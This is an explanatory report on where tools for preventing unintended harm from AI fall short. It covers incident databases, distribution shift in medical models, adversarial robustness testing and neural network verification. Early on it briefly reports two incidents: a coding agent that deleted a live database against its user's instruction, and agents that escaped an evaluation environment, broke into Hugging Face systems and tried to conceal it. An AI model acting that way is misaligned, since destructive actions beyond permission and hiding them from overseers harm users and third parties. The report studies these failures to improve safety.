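# Gaps in technical and governance tools for preventing unintended harm from AI systems

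## Unintended harm and the tools meant to prevent it

Unintended harm from artificial intelligence (AI) is harm that neither the system's developer nor its user was trying to cause. For example, a system may give wrong answers, treat groups of people unequally, or take actions that nobody asked for. Misuse is a separate problem, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to do damage.

Two events from 2025 illustrate the difference. In July an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by acting in software or in the world, deleted a company's live database on an online coding platform, although its user had asked it to pause changes to the code. The platform then hurriedly separated development databases from live ones, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). In March the Chinese actor Jin Dong spoke publicly about fraudsters who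 used AI-generated videos of him to convince fans, most of them older women, that he was in touch with them privately. Some fans sent money, and one nearly divorced her husband. The case appears in *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The coding agent acted against its user's wishes, while the video software did what the fraudsters wanted.

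The definition of unintended harm depends on what people wanted, even when the machine's behaviour looks purposeful. In the summer of 2026, agents running on an OpenAI model got out of their test environment during an internal evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine learning company, and tried to hide what they had done. *AI safety*, a briefing from the UK's House of Commons Library (Rough, 2026), lists this among several incidents in which agents went beyond what their operators intended. The incident counts as unintended harm because no person was trying to cause it.

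### Models, systems and benchmarks

Most AI systems are built around a model, a program that gets its behaviour from patterns in a large body of examples called training data. If the training data under-represent a group of people, the model may serve that group badly. Rough gives the example of diagnostic tools that work less well for minority ethnic patients. Some models do one job, such as scoring the risk that a defendant will reoffend, while general-purpose models can do many, including writing text, producing images and operating a computer.

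An AI system is the model together with its data, software, users and setting. One model can be part of many systems, and different organisations may be responsible for different parts. OpenAI both develops ChatGPT and deploys it, or puts it into use. If OpenAI built a customer service chatbot for an insurance company, the insurer would be the deployer and its customers the users. Testing only the model would then miss any risk that the insurer's records, instructions and staff added.

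A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Good scores are weaker evidence than they appear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evaluation gap" in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks.

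Robustness is how well a model keeps performing when its inputs differ from those in its training data. Fairness is the absence of unjustified disadvantage for particular people or groups, and a fairness metric quantifies it by comparing how a system treats different groups. Interoperability is the ability of models, test software, records and rules from different makers to work together without losing meaning. It differs from interpretability, which is about understanding a model's inner workings. A model can exchange data and test results with other companies' software even if its own engineers don't understand how it works.

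### How unintended harm arises

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives the most useful account of the causes of harm, because it starts from real events. Hoffmann's research centre, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, had already examined more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. For each case, CSET traced the chain of events from the system's deployment to the harm, and required a direct link between the harm and what the system did. Hoffmann identified six recurring mechanisms in these chains, then checked them against a random sample of 200 incidents.

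Three of the mechanisms are intentional: systems built to do harm, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and what Hoffmann calls integration harm.

AI failures, meaning errors, malfunctions, declining performance and biased output, contributed to 89 of the 200 sampled incidents, more than any other mechanism. One well-known case is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to score defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that it wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. In Arkansas, an algorithm that allotted hours of home care to people with disabilities mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of beneficiaries. Neither the state agency nor the vendor noticed until a lawsuit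 forced them to inspect the software.

Most of the technical tools aim at this mechanism. Robustness tests and mathematical proofs look for inputs that make a model go wrong, reliability tests check whether a system succeeds when given the same task again, and fairness metrics compare errors between groups. Standards set out how to do such testing, and audits check whether it was done properly. Hoffmann expects some failures to get through anyway, and so wants deployers to offer complaint procedures with human review. The Arkansas case supports this, since the error came to light only through the people who had lost care.

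Human oversight can fail to catch a system's mistakes. The testing organisation ETS used voice recognition to detect cheating on an English test that immigrants took for UK visas. Over three years, the software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious. Two staff members had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, yet they agreed on more than half of the flagged tests. The UK government then cancelled visas and began deportations. Hoffmann suspects automation bias, the tendency to treat a machine's output as more objective than it is. One suitable tool is a periodic audit of decisions in bulk, which would have shown that the software was flagging nearly everyone. Better interfaces are another, since US investigators found many crashes in which a car's driver-assistance system handed control back less than a second before impact.

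Tools that try to improve the overseer's judgement have a poorer record. Explanations of a system's output, which ought to help people question it, have made their biases worse in some experiments. People who knew little about AI relied too heavily on its advice, while people who knew more tended to distrust it too much, and their decisions became less accurate.

Integration harm occurs when a system works as designed but its side effects hurt people in the setting where it is used. Starbucks introduced software that fitted staff shifts to predicted customer traffic. Workers' schedules changed constantly and at short notice, and their weekly hours varied widely. A more accurate traffic forecast would not have made their hours steadier. In Chicago, the police adopted ShotSpotter, which detects gunfire by sound. A 2024 evaluation found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day, double the earlier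 number, and that officers consequently took longer to reach emergency callers and made fewer arrests on those calls. The tool meant to prevent this kind of harm is the impact assessment, a structured set of questions about likely effects that an organisation answers before it uses a system, preferably after consulting the people who would be affected. Several governments publish their own versions.

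Hoffmann acknowledges that the boundaries between these mechanisms are rough. Several can operate in one incident, and intent is a matter of degree, with negligence and reckless disregard lying between accident and design. When the evidence didn't settle whether a case was integration harm or harm by design, Hoffmann assumed the harm was unintended, which may inflate the integration category slightly. The figure of 89 also rests on one analyst's reading of the reports, and such readings differ. In a pilot for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers separately classified the same ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm scored 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Ten incidents is a tiny sample, but the result is a reason not to rely on exact proportions.

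Hoffmann also concluded in October 2025 that harm had so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, since narrow, single-purpose systems caused much of it. The later Hugging Face break-in required capabilities that systems such as shift schedulers and risk scores lack.

### What incident counts can show

Stanford HAI counted 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. The yearly number had stayed below 100 until 2022. The 55% increase is close to the 56.4% that Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) gave for the year before. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers cases automatically from news in many languages. It also shows a rise, but its counts are much higher, with 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month. The AI Incident Database, whose human editors check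 each submission, averaged about 30 a month in 2025. Since these two counts of the same phenomenon differ roughly tenfold, neither should be treated as the true number.

Both totals also mix unintended harm with misuse, so a rise in either could come entirely from fraud. The OECD defines an AI incident by its result, regardless of intent. That result can be injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026 into themes. Scams and impersonation, political influence operations and synthetic sexual images account for 64 entries, most of them deliberate. Another 18 concern robots, vehicles and other systems in the physical world, including a driverless Waymo taxi that entered a flooded road in San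 Antonio and was swept into a waterway. Another 19 concern legal filings, policy papers and journalism, many with invented citations.

An entry's date is a poor guide to when the harm occurred. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021 that followed a false face-recognition lead, and Google's failure to send urgent earthquake warnings to millions of people in Turkey in February 2023. Editors' interests also affect which incidents are added. After noticing reports of AI-generated media around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched older local press coverage and added at least fifteen entries about the small country. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

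Incident databases depend on press coverage for their entries. Stanford HAI notes a tilt towards English-language media and conspicuous cases, and Hoffmann suspects that integration harm is under-represented because it is less newsworthy. The databases also miss harm that isn't a distinct event, such as a student learning less because they rely too much on AI. Official reporting could fill part of the gap, but the World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents.

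The counts also don't account for how much AI is used. Use has grown very fast, so incidents could rise even if each use became safer. The press-based totals also differ from the results of a business survey by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey, which did not cover China. In that survey, the share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. None of these figures measures how often AI use causes harm. Incident records are much better evidence of how harm happens, which is what Hoffmann used them to study.

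### The supply of tools

Many tools exist for preventing such harm. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks, and the Implementation* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) analysed the OECD's public catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, which held 938 entries on 17 July 2025. The catalogue's technical tools are software for building or testing a system. Its procedural tools include checklists, assessment frameworks and template policies. Educational tools, such as courses and guides, are the least common. Twenty-four of the entries are trust marks, labels or certificates that an organisation can earn by meeting set criteria.

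Transparency, which means disclosing how a system was made and what it is for, has the most tools, followed by fairness and robustness. Few tools address digital security or explainability, the ability to give an understandable reason for a particular output. Papademas and colleagues suggest that bias and stability are easier to measure and have drawn stronger public and regulatory pressure. Explaining a decision or securing a system tends to need custom work that does not fit into a reusable software library.

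The trust marks concentrate on the late stages of a system's life: testing and validation before release, and monitoring in use. They give much less guidance on planning a system or collecting its data, and a flaw in the data may be hard to remove by the time of a final check. This imbalance matters most for integration harm, because asking who will bear the side effects is most useful before anyone commits to the system. The marks are also aimed mainly at data scientists, developers and business leaders, and seldom at the policymakers who might want to rely on them.

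These findings have limits, several of which Papademas and colleagues acknowledge. They accepted the OECD's labels without recoding the entries, and their results depend on the catalogue's inclusion rules and selection biases. They place defence against adversarial attacks under security, while Stanford HAI's definition of robustness includes adversarial events, so part of the shortage of security tools may result from how tools are labelled. The finding about late stages covers only the 24 trust marks, so it does not show when in development the other 914 tools apply.

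The study is also purely descriptive, counting tools without measuring how many organisations use them or whether they work, which only validation studies of individual tools could establish. Public benchmarks give one hint about use. Stanford HAI checked for published results from seven prominent models from around the start of 2026 on nine benchmarks for safety and responsible AI. Only one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had results for more than two. Stanford HAI adds that developers run internal tests but rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare.

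## Testing models on unfamiliar and altered inputs

Developers usually measure a model's accuracy on held-out data, examples they set aside before training. These normally come from the same source as the training data, such as the same hospitals or cameras over the same period. Accuracy on them is a fair estimate of how the model will do on more data from that source, but a poor one of how it will do after a distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use.

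A model can also score well by relying on a pattern that exists only in one collection of data. Held-out examples from that collection contain the same pattern, so testing on them does not expose the mistake.

### Kinds of distribution shift

In the simplest kind of shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, a hospital might buy a scanner that makes darker images, but a radiologist would still reach the same diagnoses from them.

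Class frequencies can change too. Suppose a model detects 80% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 10% of patients without pneumonia. About 80% of its flags are correct where 34% of patients have pneumonia, but only about 7% where 1% have it, even though the model is no worse at recognising either group.

The right answer for the same input can also change. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has more than one accepted definition, and a patient may meet one but not another. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record-keeping software, sells a model that predicts sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports that the model's second version was trained using a definition called Sepsis-3. At a hospital that uses another definition, some of the right answers differ even for the same patients.

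These kinds of shift need different remedies. More varied training images may help with a new scanner. If only the class frequencies have changed, a hospital can often adjust the score at which the model raises an alarm. If the right answers have changed, someone has to label new examples and retrain the model. Real shifts often combine these changes. For example, a new hospital may have different machines, sicker patients and its own diagnostic habits.

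### Medical models at new hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, then tested it on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai, but 0.815 on those from Indiana.

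Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and only 1.2% of NIH's, so the hospital was a strong clue to the diagnosis. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network also identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of these X-rays, partly from details such as the markers for left and right.

When Zech and colleagues scored the pneumonia model within each hospital separately, where this clue was useless, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The Indiana result was therefore in line with the model's real diagnostic skill, which the held-out score of 0.931 had overstated.

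To check this explanation, they built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as on held-out data. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, its score rose on held-out data but not in Indiana. But Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the true AUC there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. Curators had also labelled Indiana's images by hand, while software extracted the other hospitals' labels from radiologists' reports, so "pneumonia" may not have meant quite the same thing.

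*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside evaluations of the first version of Epic's sepsis model found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) found that Epic's other prediction tools performed worse in outside studies than Epic had reported, and that results varied widely between studies.

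Epic's second sepsis model, which can be tuned to each hospital's records, has performed better than the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The second model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86.

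It still needed different alarm thresholds at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the threshold at 14, while Emory Healthcare could set it at 37. Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold. Even at suitable thresholds, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The AUCs also exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site, because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to run its own validation. This advice applies widely, since 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025 and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

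### Worst-case error

Testing for natural shift requires data from another place or time. A tester can instead alter existing test inputs and search for the changes that most hurt the model's performance. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong.

Ordinary error is the average error over the inputs a model is likely to meet. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their work on a stricter quantity:

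worst-case error = E [ max over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

x is an input, y is its right answer, f is the model and L measures the error. The change δ can be anything whose size, ‖δ‖, is at most ε. The maximum is the error under the most damaging allowed change to each input, and the expected value, E, averages these errors over all inputs. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, 1 minus this average worst-case error is the model's robust accuracy. Size is often defined as the largest change to any single pixel, so ε limits every pixel equally.

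Deliberate attacks are a form of misuse, but searching for altered inputs that make a model fail also helps prevent accidents. If no change within a given limit can make the model fail, no accidental change within that limit can either.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why tiny changes to a model's inputs can have a large effect on its output. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs, such as the pixels of a 100-by-100 image, and that the average absolute weight is 0.01. If each input with a positive weight is raised by 0.01 and each input with a negative weight is lowered by 0.01, every change pushes the output upwards, and together they move it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If a score above 0 means pneumonia, an image that scored −0.4 now scores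 0.6 and gets the opposite diagnosis.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. If all the weights were equally large, random changes would typically move the output by about 0.01, a hundredth as much. This is why a model can cope well with random noise and still fail when someone chooses the changes carefully.

Modern neural networks are not linear, and Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that they behave almost linearly near a given input has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks were markedly less linear in the direction of an adversarial change than in a random direction. A linear model shows how small changes can add up, but it does not fully explain why deep networks fail.

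### A test run

The tester first chooses how much each input may change. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, testers commonly let each colour value change by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. People can still easily recognise the altered pictures.

The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, generates altered images by calculating whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the model's error, then moving every value by the full ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and returns to the allowed range whenever a step goes outside it. Neither method is certain to find the worst change. However, Mądry and colleagues restarted projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around each of several images and reached very similar errors each time, which suggests that attacks of this type would rarely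 do much better.

The tester then measures the drop in accuracy. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists a model with ordinary training that classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but 0% after an attack within this limit.

In robust training, also called adversarial training, developers generate altered images throughout training and teach the model to classify them correctly. In an early experiment on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to reduce the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise left the error rate at 86% or higher, as expected from the linear example.

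Finally, the tester has to attack the retrained model again, preferably with a stronger method than the one used in training. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), some models trained against a one-step attack still classified about 80% of ordinary images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0% under a stronger attack. Results also differed between two strong attacks, with one model scoring 51.31% under projected gradient descent and 42.43% under AutoAttack, which combines several attacks.

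The same sequence works for natural shift. A developer could test a model at a new hospital, measure the drop in performance, and retrain on that hospital's data. The final test should be at a different hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a model on pooled data from two hospitals, and it performed very well when tested on those two but worse elsewhere.

### Toolkits, leaderboards and test datasets

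The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is an open-source library that IBM started. It uses a trained model and test data to generate altered inputs, and the user chooses the attack and the limit on how much it can change each input. The user can then run the altered inputs through the model to measure the drop in accuracy. The library can also carry out robust training. Because users choose the attack, they can make a model look more robust than it is by choosing a weak one.

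RobustBench removes most of that choice. It tests a trained image classifier with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and has no settings to adjust. Some of the attacks use the model's inner workings and others use only its outputs. RobustBench reports the model's ordinary accuracy and its robust accuracy, meaning its accuracy under attack, and ranks it on a leaderboard. It also offers more than 80 of the models for download. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still described AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool in September 2026.

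Because AutoAttack is a fixed test, a defence can be better at resisting it than other attacks. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design for one specific model, and lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. One entry's robust accuracy fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20%.

The table shows the top entries on three image collections. The CIFAR figures are from the RobustBench leaderboard. The ImageNet figures and the last column are from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared the leaderboard's models with models that had only ordinary training.

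| Image collection | Largest change per value | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best accuracy with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The CIFAR-10 leader topped the list in April 2026 but dates from 2024, as do the newest models in Bunzel's comparison. Mądry and colleagues' earlier model, presented at a 2018 conference, scores 44.04%. The CIFAR-10 runner-up once led with 75.28%, until a further attack cut its score to 73.10%. The ImageNet leader uses the same defence and its score comes from AutoAttack alone, so that score may also be too high.

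Corruption datasets test milder but more ordinary damage. CIFAR-10-C, which RobustBench also uses, contains the CIFAR-10 test photographs with added noise, blur, fog and similar effects at several levels of severity. Testers measure the model's accuracy for each effect and level. Shift datasets such as WILDS keep whole hospitals, regions or periods out of the training data, so testers can compare accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar sources. These datasets come closest to Zech and colleagues' test, but every new setting requires collecting and labelling real data.

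Dioptra is a testbed from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Users supply a model, a dataset, and a description of an experiment, including the attacks and defences to try. Dioptra runs the experiment and records the measurements and settings so that another team can repeat the work. It does not rank models or set a pass mark.

### Where these tests fall short

All these tests cover only changes that someone thought of. Before Zech and colleagues' study, a developer listing image corruptions would probably have included blur and noise but not the markers for left and right. High robust accuracy within the ε limit is also no evidence of how a model will do on X-rays from another hospital, which differ from the training images by far more than a few steps per pixel.

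Robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another, even when both are small mathematical changes. For example, a model may withstand changes when the limit is on each pixel but fail when the limit is on the total change across the image, or the reverse. *Auto-ART* (2026), a system for automated robustness testing, found an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points between types of allowed change across ten models.

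AutoAttack is also of little use for comparing models that have had only ordinary training, since *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that it pushed nearly all of them below 10% accuracy. Critics cited in that paper also say that its changes to images can be easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution.

Robust training can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Bunzel examined 186 robust models and compared each with an ordinarily trained model of the same or a similar design. The average loss ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the images and the type of change. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the range was 4.0 to 14.0 points. The loss has been shrinking, at least on ImageNet, where robust models from 2019 averaged 62.56% accuracy on ordinary images and those from 2024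 averaged 77.35%.

Robust training can be a bad trade when the goal is to prevent unintended harm. A hospital that gives up several percentage points of diagnostic accuracy gains protection against precisely chosen changes that are unlikely to occur by accident. Robust training makes more sense where attackers are a real concern, or where tests show that it also helps with the shifts in inputs a particular system will encounter.

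A high robust accuracy score is also only as reliable as the attacks used to measure it. Ruling out every change to the input, within a set limit, that could make the model fail requires a mathematical proof, an approach known as certified robustness. These leaderboards test image classifiers, which give one answer per picture. Language models and agents need further tests, partly because they can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

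### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and drift

Since no test covers every shift, developers can also monitor the system after release. A detector scores how unusual each input is, based on the model's confidence or the input's distance from the training examples. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the input to a person or declines to answer.

Confidence is a weak basis for choosing which answers to review, because models can assign high confidence to wrong answers. One network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked had an average confidence of 97.6% on adversarial examples. A similar network given robust training made far fewer mistakes, but its average confidence in them was still 81.4%. A confidence threshold high enough to catch such errors would also send many correct answers for review.

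Distance from the training data has a different problem, which is that models sometimes get unfamiliar inputs right. The network that Zech and colleagues trained on Mount Sinai's X-rays scored 0.802 on images from that hospital, 0.717 on NIH's and 0.756 on Indiana's. The drop on Indiana's images could have been due to chance. Both outside sets came from unfamiliar hospitals, so an alarm for unfamiliar images could have gone off for both without showing how much accuracy the model had lost.

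Drift monitoring software compares a batch of recent data with data from a reference period and raises an alarm when the difference passes a set limit. A change in the inputs is visible straight away, and a change in class frequencies often appears as a change in how often the model gives each answer. If the relation between inputs and correct answers changes, the inputs and the model's answers may look the same as before. The only sure way to detect this is to compare the model's answers with correct ones, which may arrive months later or never.

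A model's performance can drift over time even within a single hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a model for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays on two datasets from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the dataset ending in February 2021 and 0.67 on the one ending in January 2022. Measuring this drop required confirmed COVID-19 diagnoses, and many uses of AI don't routinely produce a comparable way to check the model's output.

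### What robustness auditors lack

Someone outside the development team may need to judge whether this testing and monitoring is good enough. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (October 2026) say in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that a robustness audit should start from a specific claim. The claim names the system, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions and the pass mark. For example, a developer might claim that an image classifier will keep a stated minimum accuracy under a stated level of noise. The auditor then judges whether the evidence supports the claim.

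Auditors have no agreed way to test models on unfamiliar and altered inputs. Studies use different attacks, levels of severity, datasets and pass marks, so their results are hard to compare. The European Union's AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of robustness from high-risk systems, but it does not spell out how an auditor should establish that. Auditors may also have access only to a system's answers, which lets them run tests but not inspect the model's inner workings or the developer's own results.

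Auditors struggle to say how far a result for the model applies to the whole system. Evidence also goes out of date when the data, the model or its setting changes, so auditors need a rule for when to test again.

Owotogbe and colleagues drew 43 requirements for auditing methods from 74 earlier studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. The requirements include standard measures, a clear scope, independent review, sufficient access and continuous monitoring. Practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in 81.2% of the ratings. Their comments led to a 44th requirement, that auditors identify the outside models, data and services a system depends on and state how limited access to them weakens the audit's conclusion.

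The 43 requirements are a useful checklist of what is missing, but the survey is weak evidence about which matter most. Only about 8% of the people invited responded, and 41 of the requirements met the study's threshold for strong support, so an auditor with a small budget has little basis for choosing among them. Many of the requirements also identify a need without providing what would meet it. For instance, auditors should use standard measures "where available", but the list does not supply any. Owotogbe and colleagues have not yet tried the requirements in a real audit.

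## Proving that a model's answer will hold

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed robust. Certified robustness avoids this problem because a proof guarantees that the model's answer will stay the same for every change to the input within a stated limit, including changes that nobody tried.

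The guarantee usually covers one input at a time. For a particular chest X-ray, it might establish that no change of up to one brightness step per pixel will alter the model's diagnosis. The diagnosis could still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the answer is both correct and provably stable. Calculating it requires the correct answers, which a hospital does not have for a new patient.

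### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns an ordinary classifier, the base model, into a "smoothed" one with a guarantee. It works for networks of any size or design because it uses only the base model's answers:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every value in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
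2. Run the base model on all the copies. The most common answer becomes the smoothed model's answer.
3. From the counts, calculate a lower bound, p, on the probability that the base model gives this answer to a noisy copy.
4. If there are two possible answers and p is above 0.5, no change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the smoothed model's answer.

Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable falls below the point z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ converts that probability back to z. The size of a change is its straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value.

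The formula comes from considering the worst-case base model. Changing the image by δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. Cohen and colleagues show that, among all base models with the same p, this lowers the original answer's probability most when the boundary between the two answers is flat and at right angles to the movement. The boundary starts Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, and the change brings it ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations closer. The original answer's probability becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Any other base model with the same p does at least as well. The formula remains valid with more than two classes, since no other answer can have a probability above 1 − p.

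Suppose that colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so the certified radius is about 1.16. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, the square root of which is about 388. A change spread evenly over the image can therefore be up to 1.16 / 388, or about 0.003 per value, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps. A change to only a few pixels can be far more visible. Even a radius of 1.0 allows ten pixels to change by 80 steps each.

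The exact probability p cannot be calculated for a neural network, so testers estimate it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the likely answer and 100,000 more to estimate p, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Even if all 100,000 copies received the same answer, the certified radius would be slightly under 4σ. Predicting without a certificate took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the smoothed model then gave no answer 12% of the time.

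More noise allows a larger radius but makes images harder to recognise. At a radius of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues' best ImageNet model had a certified accuracy of 49% and an ordinary accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3.0, their best model had a certified accuracy of 12% and an ordinary accuracy of 44%. These 2019 results don't show what the best methods achieve today.

### Bounding each layer and splitting cases

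Formal verification analyses the network itself. A verifier starts with the full range of allowed inputs and calculates the lowest and highest values each unit in the first layer could produce. It uses those bounds to calculate the next layer's, and so on through to the output. If the right class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, the network's answer is certain to be right for every allowed input.

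Simple bounds are often too loose. For example, a tiny network might take an input x between −1 and 1. One unit outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, another outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise, and the network adds the two outputs. The task is to prove that the total never exceeds 1.5. Each unit can reach 1, so the simple bounds allow a total of 2 and the proof fails.

The verifier can then split the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second unit outputs 0 and the total is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and the total is again at most 1. The property holds in both cases, so it holds for every allowed input.

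The computation needed for splitting grows quickly, because n units that could each be on or off can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. The best verifiers reduce the number of splits by using tighter bounds that track how each unit depends on the input. A run ends with a proof, a counterexample (an allowed input that breaks the property), or no answer if time runs out.

### The 2026 verification competition

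An annual competition shows what these methods can do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools, which the organisers ran on rented computers of equal cost. Each question consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. The main track had 24 sets of questions, up from 16 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

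The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 questions (93.8%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks had between about 100 and 138 million parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), whereas large language models have billions. The table gives the winner's results on six of the sets.

| Network's task | Parameters | Time limit per question | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share solved |
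|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 100% |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 80% |
| Photographs, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
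| Photographs, VGG16 | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 100% |

Size is only part of what makes a network hard to verify. Some of the questions about VGG16, the largest network, allowed changes to just one pixel. The vision transformers are tiny, but transformers, the design behind most language models, contain operations that are harder to bound. The vision transformer set also excluded the questions that a basic method could answer.

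The overall rate is therefore not an estimate of how often verification would succeed on networks in general. Almost a third of the questions came from sentence classification alone, and without those questions the winner's rate falls to about 91%.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers scored as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94. For most questions nobody knows the right answer beforehand, so the organisers can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. ACT, which finished tenth, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer questions. These proofs may be a real advance, but the designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so a false proof was unlikely to be caught. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other questions.

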